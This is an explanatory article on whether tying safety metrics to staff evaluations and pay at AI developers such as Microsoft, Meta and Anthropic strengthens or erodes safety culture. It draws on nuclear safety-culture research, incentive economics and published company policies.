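# Safety Metrics in Employee Evaluations and Safety Culture at AI Developers

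## Safety culture and the parts of a safety score

A safety metric is a number or rating meant to represent how safely a person, team or company works. Companies in dangerous industries have long tied rewards such as pay, bonuses, promotions and performance ratings to these metrics. AI developers are companies that train advanced AI models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, and some of them now tie rewards to security or safety. Managers who do this hope that staff will take more care. Critics expect staff to learn how to satisfy the score, and expect the company's safety culture to suffer as a result. Safety culture means the shared habits and expectations that determine how people treat danger when no rule applies and no manager is watching.

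Microsoft made security part of every employee's regular performance review in August 2024, after Chinese and Russian hackers had broken into its systems and a US government review board had called its security culture "inadequate". Kathleen Hogan, the company's chief people officer, told employees that each of them would set a "Security Core Priority", GeekWire reported. One part of the priority is the same for everyone, and in an optional part employees describe what it means in their own job. Hogan's memo, quoted in GPA's *After IT outage Microsoft will link employee rewards to prioritising security* (2024), described the priority as "a key input for managers" when they recommend rewards. The company did not disclose how much of a bonus would depend on it.

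Suppose one of those employees is an engineer who maintains the software that controls which staff can copy a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. She and her manager agree that she will close forty known flaws by June. Some of the effects are what Hogan wanted. She fixes a permissions bug that she had put off for a year, and when a product team asks her for a new feature, she has a reason to refuse that her manager must respect. But she also starts with the flaws that are quickest to fix. She notices an odd pattern in the access logs but doesn't investigate, because she thinks it would take two weeks and might turn up nothing, and nobody has listed it as a flaw. In May, weeks before her review, she finds that a mistake of her own left the weights exposed for a month, and she can either report it or quietly fix it.

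Hogan wrote that the priority was not a "check-the-box compliance exercise" and asked staff to speak up and look for problems on their own initiative. The way her manager treated the log pattern and the May mistake would show this engineer whether the manager wanted the same.

### Culture, climate and compliance

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in 1986 in a report on the Chernobyl accident. The group's *Safety Culture* (1991), published by the IAEA, gave it a proper definition: the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that gives safety issues at nuclear plants, "as an overriding priority", the attention that their significance warrants. The IAEA's 2016 wording, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces, covers protection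 and safety in general. Under both definitions, attention should be proportional to significance, but a plain count of closed flaws gives trivial and grave flaws equal weight.

INSAG divided safety culture into a framework that management provides and the way staff respond to it. It wanted individuals to have a questioning attitude, take a rigorous and prudent approach, and communicate. Nobody can observe these directly, so the group looked for tangible signs of them and listed dozens of questions that an organisation could ask itself. One was what an operator would do if he thought a step in a written procedure was a mistake.

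That question separates culture from compliance, which is doing what a rule requires. A compliant operator could just carry out the step, whereas INSAG wanted him to stop, think and ask. The group also wanted staff to follow procedures strictly even when they knew a quicker way, so it counted compliance as part of the culture. But it held that good practices are "not sufficient if applied mechanically". The IAEA's *Developing Safety Culture in Nuclear Activities* (1998) turned this into three stages. An organisation first treats safety as a demand from governments and regulators, later makes good safety performance its own goal, and finally believes that it can always improve. It can show features of all three stages at once. By that scheme, an AI developer that adds a safety item to its reviews only because a regulator asked is still at the first stage, however good the scores.

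Safety climate is the part of safety culture that surveys can measure. Griffin and Curcuruto (2016), in *Safety Climate in Organizations*, define it by employees' shared perceptions of safety policies, procedures and practices, and treat a climate survey as a snapshot that indicates the underlying culture. Typical questions are whether management gives safety high priority and whether people share safety information openly. Researchers often blur culture and climate, and many studies of "culture" use climate questionnaires. *From concept to practice*, a paper on dentistry, distinguishes them by method, assigning interviews and focus groups to culture and questionnaires to climate.

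The distinction matters once pay depends on a survey. Climate surveys can help predict accidents, and Griffin and Curcuruto cite a 2006 meta-analysis in which surveys limited to perceptions did so better than those that also covered attitudes. But *Issues and complexities in safety culture assessment in healthcare* (Ellis, Falkland and colleagues, 2023) counts more than 51 definitions of safety culture and at least 220 surveys, and argues that questionnaires tend to measure surface beliefs and miss the underlying assumptions. It also describes a French university hospital where the worst department's teamwork score rose by more than 10% when analysts averaged the answers instead of counting the share of positive ones. If the department head's bonus had depended on that score, the change of formula alone could have earned it.

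There is a deeper objection to the idea that a company can adjust its culture with a review form. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what past disasters mean for AI, repeats the sociologist Susan Silbey's warning that engineers tend to think of culture as an operating system to be installed. It argues that culture determines which safety actions people see as possible and legitimate, but does not carry them out. A good culture lets a junior pilot overrule a senior one, but whether that decision stands depends on whether the airline has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe.

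They support this with experiments on team dissent, in which appointing a devil's advocate had limited effect when the others saw the dissent as a procedural exercise. The rest of their evidence is accident histories, which are useful for explaining how a safety role became hollow but poor evidence of how often that happens. Their warning therefore does not prove that scoring fails. It implies that a company can add the review item quickly but will have to wait to see how it affects the culture.

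### The anatomy of a tied metric

Two companies can both truthfully say that they "evaluate staff on safety" but do it in very different ways. The table compares Microsoft's 2024 design with a hypothetical one that relies on a count.

| Part | Microsoft's Security Core Priority, 2024 | An invented count-based design |
|---|---|---|
| What is measured | Progress and impact on security, in the manager's view | Listed security flaws closed |
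| Level | Each employee | A team of eight |
| Target | Agreed between employee and manager | 90% closed within 30 days |
| Weight | Undisclosed | One fifth of the bonus |
| Judge | The employee's manager | An automatic count |
| Consequence | The manager's recommendation on rewards | Bonus paid or withheld |

Changing one part of a safety score can change behaviour even if the other parts stay the same. A manager who judges by eye can give credit for the two weeks spent on the odd log pattern, but can also favour a friend. An automatic count prevents both. A team-level score lets colleagues help one another with an ugly flaw, but it also gives each of them a reason to leave the work to someone else. Executives decide launch dates and budgets, so tying part of their pay to safety can influence decisions that an engineer's rating cannot.

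Weight is the part most likely to mislead outsiders, because the published percentage can differ greatly from the effective one. For example, a manager might score staff from 1 to 5 on product delivery and safety, with delivery weighted at 80% and safety at 20%. If nearly everyone gets a 4 for safety while delivery scores range from 1 to 5, safety adds 0.8 to nearly every total and has almost no effect on the ranking. Outsiders can't work out the effective weight without knowing how much the safety scores vary, which companies seldom publish.

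### Outcome metrics and activity metrics

Most of a company's metrics are of two kinds. The first, outcome metrics, count harm that has happened. For an AI developer that could be thefts of model weights, leaks of customers' data, or cases in which a released model gave someone dangerous help that its safeguards should have blocked. The 2023 break-in at Microsoft can be counted as one incident, 22 organisations, or the mailboxes of more than 500 people, and a target would reward different work depending on which unit it used. Outcome metrics measure what everyone cares about, but only after the harm is done. Serious failures are also rare enough that most engineers, careful or careless, will finish any given year with a clean record.

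An activity metric counts preventive work, such as tests run on a model before launch, flaws fixed, or security training completed by staff. Some AI developers' published safety frameworks, their policies for managing catastrophic risk, already include commitments to work that could be counted this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria. Nvidia commits to regular safety drills and Anthropic to mandatory periodic training in information security, while xAI says it may survey its employees about important future developments in AI. Such practices were the exception, and eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or lower on risk culture. The scores grade written commitments, so a company may do more or less than it has promised. The main advantage of an activity metric is that an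 engineer can act on it this week. Its weakness is that a completed training course or a passed drill doesn't show whether anyone is safer.

Some indicators fall between the two kinds and describe the condition of a safeguard. INSAG's list for nuclear plants included the number and severity of significant events, the number of pending work orders, and how long safety systems were out of action. The equivalent for AI is what Stelling and colleagues call a key control indicator, a measurable proxy for how well a safeguard works, such as the share of harmful requests that a filter stops in testing. A developer could reasonably pay a team for raising that share, but the team would then also gain from an easier test.

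Whatever the company counts, it will miss some useful safety work, such as looking for a problem that nobody has listed. The engineer gave up this kind of work when she left the access logs alone.

### What erosion would look like

The claim that scoring "erodes" safety culture is of little use unless someone can say what erosion would look like. Four signs would count as evidence, but an observer would have to rule out an innocent explanation for each.

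A drop in reports of problems is the most obvious sign that staff have stopped speaking up, that is, telling someone who can act about a danger, a mistake or a doubt. It is also the easiest sign to misread, since a safer company has fewer problems to report. The mix of reports helps distinguish the two cases. INSAG regarded it as a mark of good attitudes when staff reported even errors with no apparent consequences. Staff can keep such small errors to themselves far more easily than large failures, so if reports of small errors disappear while serious incidents continue at the old rate, people have probably stopped speaking up.

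If staff neglected safety work that their score doesn't count, they would still work through the listed hazards, but they would stop raising new ones, and outsiders would find those instead. AI developers are vulnerable to this. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve frameworks score near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

A drop in willingness to delay launches also shows up in how often people asked for a postponement on safety grounds, who asked, and what rating they received next. Requests for postponement should be counted separately from postponements granted. Kroll and colleagues recount, for example, that before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching in the cold, but their warnings did not determine the decision.

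The remaining sign is that scores improve but failures don't decline. To detect it, someone without a bonus at stake has to count the failures. Outside auditors are the natural candidates, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an auditor can easily examine what is most legible instead of what matters most for risk. They want auditors to know what incentives the writers of internal documents faced, and they expect staff interviews to reveal habitual corner-cutting that the documents would not. Counting also has to begin before the developer starts paying the bonuses, so that there are earlier figures to compare.

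### Two rival claims

The argument for tying evaluations to safety is that people neglect what nobody evaluates. An engineer with a fixed number of hours learns from her review which of them count, so a review that leaves out safety still favors shipping. Kroll and colleagues list this among the lessons that the AI industry has yet to learn from disasters such as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, noting that targets reward releases and growth and that shipping takes priority over mitigation. INSAG took the same view of nuclear power stations. It wanted incentives to depend on safety performance as well as output, and it suggested that annual appraisals might include a section on attitude to safety. Microsoft's decisions are consistent with this argument. In May 2024 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. Three months later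 the company added security to every employee's review, presumably because management did not think the instruction was enough.

The opposing claim is that people fake what is evaluated. Once a rating depends on a number, the easiest way to get a good rating may be to raise the number without improving safety, and the people who know the system from inside are best placed to do that. Kroll and colleagues describe organisations that perform risk management as an end in itself, disconnected from any reduction in risk. INSAG recommended safety-related incentives, but two paragraphs later it warned managers not to apply sanctions in a way that encourages staff to conceal errors.

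Both claims can be true of the same engineer in the same year. Her review led her to fix the old permissions bug and to ignore the log pattern. The dispute is about how much real work the score prompts, how much unscored work it displaces, and whether her evaluators can tell a real improvement from a staged one. Researchers have seldom been able to study this inside AI developers, and most of the evidence comes from hospitals, banks, refineries and laboratory experiments.

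Scoring employees on safety can undermine it in five ways. First, staff shift their effort from unscored tasks to scored ones. Second, a score can stay good while a danger it doesn't measure grows, as happened with the injury record at BP's Texas City refinery before the 2005 explosion. Third, staff raise the number without improving what it stands for. This is called gaming, and it is the reason for Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Fourth, people stop reporting problems when the reports count against them or their team. Fifth, a reward can weaken the reasons a person already had for working safely, which economists and psychologists call crowding out.

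## What AI developers reward today, and what the rules ask of them

Microsoft's policy resulted from a government investigation. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and outside experts, examined the 2023 break-in and published its findings in April 2024. GeekWire reported that the board wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to oversee the security reforms "directly and closely" and senior leaders to be held accountable for carrying them out. Microsoft changed senior leaders' pay first and extended the policy to ordinary staff three months later.

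### Microsoft's executives and staff

In *Security above all else* (May 2024), Microsoft's head of security, Charlie Bell, promised to base part of the senior leadership team's pay on progress in meeting "security plans and milestones". These milestones are activity metrics, which measure whether executives did the planned work, regardless of whether hackers got in. That is fair to the executives, who control the work and not the hackers, but it also means that the company grades itself against a plan it wrote.

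Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a House committee that June that one third of the individual-performance part of each senior leader's bonus would depend on a board committee's assessment of the executive's cybersecurity work, starting the next fiscal year. The individual part is only a share of the cash bonus, and Microsoft pays its top executives mostly in stock. If the individual part made up 30% of a $10 million cash bonus, the cybersecurity assessment would affect at most $1 million. Satya Nadella's total pay for the year to June 2025 was $96.4 million, according to *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026).

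The clearest case of a Microsoft executive losing money over a security failure was a bonus cut made outside any pay formula. Nadella asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for the year to June 2024 because of the breaches, and the board roughly halved it, to about $5.2 million. His total pay still rose that year, to about $79 million, because of his stock awards.

The Security Core Priority followed in August. Employees discuss their priorities with their managers, usually two or three times a year, in reviews that Microsoft calls Connects. Security joined two existing company-wide priorities, one on diversity and inclusion and one for managers, and Kathleen Hogan wrote in her memo that it would follow the same process. Microsoft did not disclose how the new priority would affect bonuses, but the week before, it had promised staff a one-time cash award worth an extra 10% to 25% of their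 annual bonus.

The design gives some support to Hogan's claim that this was no "check-the-box compliance exercise", since managers can use their judgement to credit work that no list includes. But she also wrote that the priority would let the company "codify" people's contributions, and a manager who has to defend a reward will find it easier to cite a finished course than two weeks spent on a suspicious log.

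Nadella's instruction in May to choose security, even over new features, is harder to reinforce through performance reviews. The manager has to credit an engineer who delays a feature to put security first, and the same manager is usually responsible for delivering that feature.

### What Microsoft's progress reports count

Bell's post set dozens of targets, many of them at 100%, including phishing-resistant sign-in for all user accounts, one central place for all security logs, and an inventory of all software. He said the company would measure adherence to its standards as formal objectives, and that top executives would review progress weekly and the board quarterly. The table sorts some of the figures Microsoft has since published. The number of removed apps comes from Bell. The others come from the company's April 2025 progress report and the blog post about it, which Computer Weekly's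 *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus* summarised.

| Published figure | Kind | What could raise it without better security |
|---|---|---|
| 99% of employees finished the required security and trust courses | Activity | Clicking through the material |
| 50,000 employees took part in the Microsoft Security Academy | Activity | Enrolling people whose jobs barely touch security |
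| 730,000 outdated or substandard apps removed | Activity | Starting with the harmless ones |
| 28,000 high-risk users moved to locked-down virtual desktops | Condition of a safeguard | Narrowing the definition of "high-risk" |
| 20% of Microsoft's own internet addresses tagged, a step towards dividing up its network | Condition of a safeguard | Tagging the least sensitive addresses first |
| $4 billion in attempted fraud stopped | Attempts blocked | More attempts by criminals |

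Course completion is the measure closest to an ordinary employee's review, but with 99% of staff finished it can hardly affect anyone's rating. The desktops are better evidence, because a stolen password does less damage if its owner works inside a sealed environment. All the percentages depend on a complete count. If a team forgets a server that falls short of the standard, the share of servers that meet it goes up. Microsoft evidently saw this problem, since a complete inventory was among its targets.

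None of these figures measures whether hackers now get in less often or how long they stay, which customers would most want to know. Bell did commit to shortening the time Microsoft takes to deal with severe cloud vulnerabilities, which is a closer measure.

In July 2025, eleven months after the review policy began, attackers broke into organisations around the world through a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft had already issued a patch, but it didn't fully fix the flaw. One incident can't show that the policy failed, because nobody knows how many break-ins there would have been without it. It does illustrate a weakness of counting closed flaws, since the count would have included this one after the first patch.

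It is unclear whether Microsoft still includes the Security Core Priority in every employee's review. The company confirmed in April 2025 that it did and has not announced a withdrawal since, but there is no clear public confirmation for 2026. Chief executive Satya Nadella's pay package fell by about 6% to $90.6 million in the year to June 2026, and Constantin, citing The Information, reports that a 5% fall in Xbox content revenue reduced Nadella's cash bonus. Outsiders cannot trace the effect of security on his pay as easily.

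### Facebook's bonus change of 2019

Facebook, now Meta, tried a broader version of the idea in February 2019, when Mark Zuckerberg told employees that their bonuses would depend partly on the company's progress on major social problems, such as misinformation and hate speech. Bonus goals had previously centred on growth.

The bonus was the employee's salary multiplied by three percentages: a target for the job, one from the employee's own review, and one for the company as a whole. Zuckerberg's change affected the company percentage. The company's filings listed several broad priorities, including progress on social issues, and a board committee set the percentage at its discretion, without giving the priorities fixed weights.

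An engineer with a $200,000 salary and a 15% target would get a $30,000 bonus if the company and individual percentages were both 100. If the committee was pleased with the year's work on misinformation and raised the company percentage to 110, she would get another $3,000. So would every colleague on the same terms, including those who did no work on misinformation. Facebook had about 36,000 employees at the time, so she could not noticeably change the company percentage herself. Her individual percentage came from a review of her own work, and if her team existed to increase the time people spent in the app, that review gave her no reason to do anything else.

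Unlike a count of closed flaws, this design gave individual employees no number they could directly affect. They could hardly game it, but it could also hardly change their daily work. It may have shown employees what leadership considered important, which a leader might reasonably want, but that effect lasts only as long as the leader keeps repeating the message.

The filings gave one percentage for the whole company and no separate score for misinformation, so the public record doesn't show how much the social goals affected bonuses or exactly when Meta dropped them. In January 2025 Meta announced the end of its US fact-checking programme. It has since begun counting employees' use of AI in their performance reviews.

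### No public score for model safety

Microsoft's priority is security, meaning the protection of systems and data from intruders. This overlaps with AI model safety when a system holds a model's weights, but it doesn't cover how the model behaves, so an engineer could earn the best possible security rating while the model she works on gives users dangerous help.

No AI developer appears to have published a policy that scores engineers or managers on model safety. The developers' safety frameworks don't specify how managers should rate employees who run safety tests or ask for another month of testing. Some companies may well score employees on safety privately, but outsiders can't tell.

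Anthropic is a natural example because it describes its culture as safety-first and had to disclose its leaders' pay when it went public. It pays each co-founder equally, according to its prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, each earn a salary of $1.4 million. In 2026 each also received about 2.9 million restricted stock units, which become shares when certain conditions are met. At the offer price of $83 a share, each executive's units are worth about $244 million.

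The units reportedly pay out in quarterly instalments over several years once Anthropic is public, provided that the Amodeis are still there. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei made US$18 million last year* (2026), a Reuters report that drew on an earlier version of the prospectus, also described part of the award as depending on staying and part on the share offering. Neither account mentions a safety condition.

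Anthropic's awards still differ greatly from those at SpaceX, which owns xAI. SpaceX gave Elon Musk two stock awards that depend on its market value. One also depends on a human colony on Mars, and the other on data centres in space. Awards like these pay for speed and scale. Anthropic pays executives for staying at the company, which at least gives them no extra money for launching a model in March instead of June, except through the share price.

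Anthropic deals with the conflict between money and safety mainly through its ownership rules. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh its stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects against the financial interests of its shareholders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, and Anthropic intends its trustees to have no financial stake in the company. This is meant to let people whose wealth doesn't depend on the next launch choose those who oversee the company. But the trust doesn't govern engineers' performance reviews, and engineers and their managers deal with most decisions about a model long before the board does.

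### Equity and the price of a delay

Any safety bonus at a leading developer would have to compete with the shares that staff already own. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*, reports that the average stake of Anthropic's 5,300 employees was worth more than $40 million at the offer price. Excluding founders, an estimated 598 employees, about one in nine, each held more than $100 million. These large holdings pull the average well above what a recent hire has.

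Suppose that delaying a model by three months would lower the share price by 5%. Someone with the average stake would lose $2 million on paper, 40 times as much as a $50,000 safety bonus.

Shares also give her a reason to be careful, because a disaster would hurt the price too. Suppose it would cut the price by 30%, taking $12 million off her stake. The delay is then worth it to her financially only if it lowers the chance of the disaster by at least 17 percentage points, or about a sixth, since a sixth of 30% is the 5% she loses from the delay. A test that lowers the chance by one percentage point is worth just $120,000 to her as a shareholder, though it might be worth a great deal to everyone else. Her calculation leaves out harm to people outside the company and any disaster that happens after she has sold her shares.

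The numbers are invented and the reasoning is crude. One engineer's decision rarely moves the price of a company worth a trillion dollars, so her personal incentive is weaker than it looks. The effect is more plausible for executives, who decide launch dates, and for the general mood among employees watching the same share price. People also care about things other than money. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stock, although Gerut notes that the pledges are not legally binding. Giving the money away weakens the personal motive, but a higher share price still means more to give.

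Anthropic seems to be aware of the problem, and it tries to use a "culture interview" to select applicants who can resist commercial pressure. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report on the process, describes an interviewer asking one applicant how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Interviewers work from suggested questions rather than a fixed script, so other applicants remembered a more general question about safety choices that might reduce revenue.

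Selection has an advantage over scoring because it happens once, before the person has anything to lose, and doesn't reward any particular behaviour on the job. But candidates can give the expected answer without meaning it. They discuss the question on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, and some pay thousands of dollars for coaching before interviews at the company. One Blind user wrote that he had honestly said he would not be happy to see the stock fall to zero, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like it. If his impression was right, the question may favour people who have learned the expected answer over people who say what they think. Mills adds that some of the sacrifices Anthropic has made for its principles may not have been so great. After its dispute with the US military, its Claude app reached the top of the US app store charts.

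Jacob Coxon resigned as an Anthropic researcher in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, after four months at the company. Employees have to stay for six months before they own any stock. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills (2026), in a second Axios report titled *Scoop*. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, and that he worried about what pressure to race would do later. One resignation is little evidence of how many others stayed because of their shares, and those people have no reason to announce it. But under the six-month rule, a new employee with doubts gives up the most by quitting just before the six months are up.

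*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, who said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew past 5,000 people. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision. Five sources, most of them former employees, are enough to take the complaint seriously but not to establish how widespread the problem is. They also can't establish whether stock caused it, since rapid hiring would dilute a culture even if employees earned only modest salaries.

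Equity can also push in the other direction, through recruitment. Amodei asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them to join. He says that after a rival hears the same reason about five times, it sets up a team to do the same thing. This incentive acts on companies and needs no metric. It depends on candidates who care about safety being scarce enough for rivals to want them, and the only evidence that it works is Amodei's description, which Fore quotes from a blog post and a conference.

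### What the rules and the raters ask

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the most specific text on staff incentives. The European Commission published the code in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

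Measure 8.3, in that chapter, commits signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture" among the people responsible for systemic risks, the large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. It lists examples of signs of such a culture. Leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff, people can challenge decisions about risk, and anonymous surveys find that staff feel comfortable raising concerns. The company also doesn't retaliate against anyone who takes well-founded concerns about these risks to the authorities, and the measure counts a negative evaluation as retaliation.

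One of the examples is that signatories should set incentives, and give staff enough independence, to discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessment of the risks. It covers the staff who assess and reduce systemic risk and aims to keep their rewards from biasing their judgement, which is quite different from asking for a safety score. A developer could satisfy it by giving the people who test a model the same bonus whether or not the model launches on time.

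If taken seriously, the wording would apply to more than bonuses. A tester with $40 million in shares has a financial interest in the result of her own test, however her performance is reviewed. But the measure offers its indicators as examples, so a signatory can cite its surveys and reporting channel and leave its equity plan unchanged.

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve safety frameworks and found little on risk culture, which they assessed on three criteria: tone from the top, a strong risk culture, and a culture in which people speak up. A company could improve on all three without changing anyone's pay or review. The frameworks were weak in many other areas too. Across all 65 criteria, the companies scored between 8% and 35%, and a company that adopted the best practice of every rival would have reached only 52%. The scores are based on written commitments, so a company can get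 credit for a sentence about incentives but not for what happens in its performance reviews.

The main US instrument is also voluntary. Several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. It also reported that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Microsoft, the one developer known to have rated all its staff on security, is not one of the six.

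None of these three commitments mentions pay. The standards for internal controls could still cover it, as they already do in finance. Under the COSO framework, which most large US companies use to check the controls behind their accounts, the board and managers are expected to ask whether performance measures and rewards still serve their purpose and whether they put people under excessive pressure. If the AI standards include a similar requirement, an auditor could ask a developer what its engineers gain from an on-time launch. If they cover only tests, access rights and record-keeping, each company will continue to decide for itself how to handle incentives.

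## How leaving safety out of evaluations shifts effort away from it

A review that leaves out safety still favours shipping, even if no one is greedy or careless. This is the basis of the strongest case for tying evaluations to safety. Of two equally able engineers, the one who spends less time checking her work will probably have more finished features to show by December. If the company promotes people on that record, she will also later decide how much time others get for checking.

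Many professionals care about doing their job well, whatever their performance reviews measure. But in the best-known economic model of the problem, rewarding one task can lead employees to neglect another even when they have this motivation.

### The multitask model

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom tried to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they have a good measure of output. They used the example of a dispute over paying American teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while critics expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the narrow skills tested.

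The simplest version has one worker and two tasks. She puts effort t₁ into a task that her employer can measure, such as shipping features, and effort t₂ into one that it can't, such as looking for dangers that nobody has listed. The employer sees only

x = t₁ + ε

where ε is random error, since a good worker can have a bad quarter. It pays her

w = αx + β

where β is a fixed wage and α is the extra pay for each unit of measured output. Her effort has a personal cost C(t₁, t₂), which grows faster the more she does. She also dislikes uncertain pay, so the job is worth this much to her:

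αt₁ + β − C(t₁, t₂) − ½rα²σ²

Here r is her dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the error.

She chooses how much effort to put into each task to maximize this total. On the measured task, she works until the cost to her of a little more effort, C₁, equals what it pays, so C₁ = α. Extra effort on the unmeasured task earns her nothing, so she stops at the point where more would become a burden, C₂ = 0. She may still put some effort into that task, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a limit, and that teachers would teach some higher skills without a bonus.

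Now the employer raises α, and she does more of the measured task. If the two tasks compete for her attention, this makes the other one more tiring, and she cuts back on it. For each extra unit of t₁ she gives up C₁₂/C₂₂ units of t₂, where C₁₂ measures how strongly the tasks compete and C₂₂ how quickly the unmeasured task tires her. (C₁₁ is the same thing for the measured task.) The best rate for the employer is then

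α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

where B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more of each task.

The part before the division sign, which matters most here, is the value of the extra measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. The rest lowers the rate further only when the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk. Suppose an extra hour of shipping is worth $100 to the company, an extra hour of looking for unlisted dangers is worth $150, and each extra hour of shipping displaces half an hour of looking. Even with a perfect measure of shipping, the company should offer a bonus of only $25 an hour, because it loses $75 worth of looking for every $100 it gains from shipping. If each hour of shipping displaced two-thirds of an hour of looking, the best bonus would be zero.

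In the extreme case, the worker has no preference between tasks, and any bonus for the measured one leads her to spend all her time on it. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a contractor renovating a house. The owner can easily check whether he finishes on time, but not how much attention he pays to detail or whether he gives helpful advice. If the job is worthless without some of that care, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus for punctuality, even though delays are common and can be very disruptive. A bonus for launching an AI model on schedule has the same problem.

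An employer can get more of a neglected task by rewarding it or by weakening the rewards for tasks that compete with it. If nobody can measure the neglected task, only the second approach works. Holmstrom and Milgrom add that the employer can redesign jobs, giving the easily measured tasks to one worker with strong incentives and the rest to another with weak ones. An AI developer could do this by hiring people to look for dangers that aren't already listed and paying them a salary that doesn't depend on launches.

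The paper's real-world evidence comes from fast-food restaurants and electronics manufacturers, and doesn't concern safety. Owners of franchised McDonald's and Burger King restaurants kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive. Makers of electronic components tended to employ their own sales staff in districts where they had trouble measuring each person's sales. The model predicts both patterns, although firms could have had other reasons for them.

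### One engineer's forty hours

The two-task version leaves out the safety work that a company can count, such as closing listed flaws. A three-task example with invented numbers shows what happens when the company rewards only that part of safety work.

In a simple model, an engineer divides 40 hours a week among shipping, safety work that counts in her evaluation, and safety work that doesn't. Each task has a pull, which combines everything that draws her to it, whether pay, praise or her own conviction. The first hour on a task is worth more to her than the twentieth, so the model sets a task's value to her at its pull times the square root of the hours she spends on it. She does best when one more hour would be worth the same on every task, which happens when she divides her hours in proportion to the squares of the pulls.

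At first, shipping has a pull of 4, counted safety work 1 and uncounted safety work 2. She splits her time in proportion to the squares of these pulls, which are 16, 1 and 4, so shipping takes 16/21 of her week. To compare outcomes, let safety equal the square root of her counted safety hours plus k times the square root of her uncounted safety hours, where k is how many times as much good uncounted work does as the same number of hours of counted work.

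| | Shipping hours | Counted safety hours | Uncounted safety hours | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulls of 4, 1 and 2 | 30.5 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 1.38 + 2.76k |
| Company raises the pull of counted safety work to 4 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 4.4 | 4.22 + 2.11k |
| Company cuts the pull of shipping to 2 | 17.8 | 4.4 | 17.8 | 2.11 + 4.22k |

Scoring the counted work adds about 16 hours to it. Nearly 13 of these come from shipping, as the company intended, and about 3 come from the uncounted work, which loses the same proportion of its time as shipping does. The change makes the company less safe only if k exceeds about 4.35, meaning that an hour of her uncounted work does more than four times as much good as an hour spent on the list. That could be true if the list contains forty trivial bugs while an odd pattern in the access logs shows a theft in progress. It is a strong assumption about safety work in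 general, so the example favours scoring the list unless the list is poor.

Reducing the incentive to ship leaves the company with exactly as many shipping hours as scoring the counted safety work does. It increases both kinds of safety work and gives the better result whenever k is above 1. But the example assumes she always works 40 hours a week. In reality she might work less if shipping mattered less to her, or leave for a rival that paid more for it. A developer would also struggle to halve the incentive to ship for someone with millions of dollars in its shares.

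The result also depends on the engineer. Her pull of 2 towards uncounted work comes mostly from conviction, and the example assumes that a new reward for counted work wouldn't weaken it. A colleague with a pull of 0.5 would spend about 35 minutes a week on uncounted work. Scoring the counted work would take away about 16 of those minutes, and would do harm only if k exceeded about 14. Scoring counted work is therefore riskier with more conscientious engineers, who would otherwise have spent more time looking for unlisted dangers.

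Researchers know less about people like him, because most earlier research on the obstacles to responsible AI (RAI) focused on its "champions". Responsible AI is the industry's name for work on making AI systems fair, safe and accountable. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) distinguishes the champions from the larger group of staff who encounter these concerns in their everyday jobs but have no existing motivation to lead on them.

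### Finance professionals on fixed pay

*Incentives and culture in risk compliance* (Sheedy, Zhang and Tam, 2019) tested how profit-based pay affects caution in an Australian experiment with 269 finance professionals. Each participant had an hour to assess up to 60 simulated investments with a calculator, and a risk policy forbade any whose possible loss exceeded a limit, however profitable it looked. According to PFL Research's *Profit-first culture study*, 20 of the 60 investments broke the limit, and participants knew that the experimenters would check 20% of their transactions.

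Some participants received a fixed payment, while others were paid according to the expected profits from their choices, minus penalties for breaking the limit. The researchers also gave some participants a description of their workplace. In the profit-focused version, which the team published in The Conversation, the manager rarely mentioned the risk policy, and top performers got away with breaking it. In the risk-focused version, managers and co-workers put risk management first.

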